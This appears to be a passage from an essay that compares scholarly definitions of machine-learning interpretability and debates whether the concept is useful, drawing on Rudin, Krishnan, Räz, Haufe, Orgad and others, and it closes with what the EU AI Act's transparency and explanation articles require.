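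The third premise depends on what people can work through, which can't be settled mathematically. The paper's example of a rule with a thousand conditions is clearly too long, but most practical cases are less obvious. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, fewer than 2% of the data scientists could accurately say what the vertical axis of an additive model's plot meant. Anyone applying the premise would therefore need experiments of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend.

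The paper presents these three premises as one example of a general method. It compares choosing other premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which leads to a different but consistent geometry. The result is a procedure for writing a different definition for each kind of user.

### A property of the model's form

Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which someone can understand a model's inner workings, at least approximately, and how it arrives at an output. They treat it mainly as a property of the model's form, independent of the data and of what scientists know about the subject. Explainability, which links the model to that knowledge, requires at least some interpretability.

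The definition separates what a model does with a suppressor from why it does so, two questions that people often confuse. In the blood-pressure model, anyone can see that each year of age lowers the log-odds by 0.05, so the model is interpretable. Explaining why requires knowing that normal blood pressure rises with age. The definition also agrees with how many practitioners use the word. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants said interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its internals. But 7 of the 15 considered "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeable.

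A t-SNE plot fits this definition less well, because the form of an embedding is just a list of vectors, one per word. Everything a viewer sees on the plot comes from the particular numbers in those vectors. The plot can still count as a rough approximation of part of a model, and Gambhir and colleagues allow for visual inspection that yields interpretability without explainability.

The values of the weights matter even more in a deep network. Gambhir and colleagues allow that special values, such as zero, can make a model simpler, but they treat this as an exception. The ten-layer zigzag network, which one sentence describes completely, could differ only in its weights from a network whose output follows no obvious pattern. Gambhir and colleagues also compare interpretability to the length of a model's shortest description, and by that measure the two networks would differ greatly.

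### How the definitions compare

| Definition | Weights of the three-word model | t-SNE plot of word vectors | Predictor function of a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretable to anyone who understands log-odds | Interpretable, even if misleading | Only if someone finds an understandable account |
| Rudin | Interpretable | Not interpretable | Not interpretable |
| Barceló and colleagues | No verdict on a single model, but linear models beat networks on two of three questions | No verdict | Networks are less interpretable than linear models on two of three questions |
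| Barbiero and colleagues | Interpretable to anyone who can do the sum | A matter of degree, once someone chooses a question | Interpretable to some user, but impractical to check |
| *The Standard Interpretable Model* | Interpretable | Not interpretable | Not interpretable unless designed around concepts |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretable | A rough approximation at best | Very hard to interpret |

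Nearly all the definitions support calling the small logistic regression interpretable, but this helps little because hardly anyone disputes that case. They differ most on the plot. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition includes it because it covers anything that helps a person understand, whereas Rudin's standard excludes it because it applies only to the model itself. Even the definitions that seem to agree about the logistic regression do so for different reasons. Rudin's standard depends on the model's weights, while the formula of Barbiero and colleagues depends only on its outputs.

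### Does the field need a definition?

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that the concept is useful. She argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning for algorithms, so no one can judge whether a technical property, such as having few weights, captures it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. They can often pursue those goals directly, and focusing on interpretability may lead them to overlook other solutions. For example, the test with African American and European American names revealed bias in sentiment-analysis systems without anyone having to interpret them.

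Krishnan adds that tracing how a network reached an output doesn't justify the output, just as listing which of a person's neurons fired doesn't give their reason for an answer. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, likewise argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing inside an algorithm than on understanding why its decision is correct. This seems right for a loan applicant who wants to know whether the bank had good grounds to refuse, but it's less helpful to an inspector who wants to know what the bank's model will do with the next thousand applicants.

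Krishnan says that her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts" (quoted in Pedeferri 2021, a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*).

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, give two replies to her argument about goals. The first is that interpretability may be valuable in itself, because understanding is among the aims of science. They concede that this isn't enough, since scientists usually want to understand phenomena worth studying, and not every model is worth studying. Their better reply is that interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes, and a person can have good reason to save money before knowing what to spend it on.

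The pneumonia project supports this comparison, because its members rejected the neural networks for fear that they might have learned patterns no one had thought to look for. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue more generally that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system, for example because nobody can list every way it might fail. A list of tests can't simply replace interpretability when the goal is to find unknown faults.

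Räz answers Krishnan's other argument, that the concept of interpretability is unclear. He agrees that it has no single meaning, and finds variety even within functional interpretability, since people understand linear models and small decision trees in different ways. Calling a model interpretable once it reaches some minimum degree would require a single scale, which Räz doubts exists, and a good reason for the cut-off.

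Räz nevertheless considers this variety harmless. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, but they can still check whether a given proof is acceptable. Similarly, once someone says which properties make a particular model understandable, it is clear what a person understands about it. He also finds that, with all four of his types of model, people first grasp the form of the function, such as a sum of curves, and then examine its parts, often by plotting them.

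The comparison with proofs is weaker than it looks. Whatever their method, all proofs share a standard of correctness, because each step has to follow from earlier ones. Interpretability has no standard as definite, although Räz does require that people can teach and verify their understanding. Researchers also already consider his four cases fairly interpretable. He acknowledges that the necessary methods don't yet exist for many other models, and these include the deep networks that people most want to understand. His argument shows that "interpretable" can have a clear meaning for an additive model, but it doesn't yet show that the word has one for a language model.

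### A test of correctness for each use

Haufe and colleagues also accept that there are several notions of explanation, but they want each to have a formal definition. They propose that researchers start by asking what users need to know, state that need as a mathematical problem, and only then design a method and test it, in theory and on data where the right answer is known. They argue that researchers currently tend to invent an algorithm first and then look for uses.

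Their main example of a formal requirement is the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it gives a feature a nonzero score only when that feature is statistically associated with the target. Logistic regression weights don't have it, because suppressors get nonzero weights. LIME and the usual versions of Shapley values don't have it either. Activation patterns meet the requirement in the two-feature examples. The requirement doesn't apply to a t-SNE plot, because the plot doesn't score features.

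Formalising a question can also show that the available data can't answer it. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and others on recourse, finding the smallest real-world change that would give someone a better outcome, such as getting a loan. In general, finding this change requires complete knowledge of the causal relations among the features. Data collected without experiments can't provide that, so Karimi and colleagues developed methods that need only partial knowledge.

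One objection is that the association property would reject some correct answers, because a developer who asks which features a model uses should be told about the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues agree that this developer needs a different explanation from a regulator checking for discrimination, or a doctor worried about features without biological relevance. They say that no single explanation could serve all three. They also admit that no formal proof can show that a mathematical problem captures what people wanted, and recommend that specialists from several fields agree on the problem.

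Their procedure is harder to follow when nobody yet knows what to ask. Caruana and colleagues, for example, noticed the effects of chest pain and chronic lung disease in the pneumonia model's plots without first formulating a problem about either.

### Judging the work by what people do with it

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They grade work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well researchers have tested whether the action helps.

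By this standard, the same weights or plot can be actionable in one project and not in another. A plot of word vectors is actionable if it leads an engineer to find and remove mislabelled training examples, but not if it only illustrates a paper. Researchers should also compare an interpretability method with simpler alternatives to show that it is worth using. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

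The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree. They want actionability to be one common measure of success, and don't require every paper to lead to an action. That answers Bau, but it also makes the proposal more modest than its title suggests.

A false explanation can also lead to a useful action. Someone might see a cluster on a t-SNE plot that doesn't exist in the full space, collect more training data for those words, and improve the classifier simply because it has more data. Orgad and colleagues partly guard against this by testing whether changing the supposed cause has the predicted effect and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Lee and colleagues make such tests central, arguing that a claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible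 and able to predict new behaviour.

Actionability can't replace a definition of interpretability because it applies to research, not to models. Orgad and colleagues still have to say which work counts as interpretability, and they count any work that aims to explain or analyse a model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them, such as employers or banks, to "interpret" the output and use it appropriately. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so deployers need to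 check which dates are in force.

Article 13 is about interpreting the output, not the model. It doesn't require anyone to be able to read the weights, and a list of weights might not be enough to interpret the output. If a hospital's model gives a patient a 0.2 risk of death, the staff need to know whether about one in five such patients die, and for which patients the model tends to be wrong. Article 13 requires instructions that include such information, for example the system's accuracy and the circumstances that can affect it.

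A plot of the model's embeddings would hardly help with this either. Article 14, on human oversight, mentions interpretation tools, but as an aid to interpreting the output correctly. Of the three senses, understanding the relation between inputs and outputs comes closest, because using an output appropriately requires some idea of when to rely on it. Still, a provider could arguably comply by supplying good instructions and error rates for a network whose predictor function nobody understands as a whole.

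Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is narrower than Orgad and colleagues suggest when they cite the article and describe the Act as mandating explainability for high-risk systems. Writing about an earlier EU data protection law, Beisbart and Räz argue that people who ask for such an explanation usually want the reasons that justify the decision. They add that giving those reasons requires some explanation of how the decision came about, but not a full account of how the model works.
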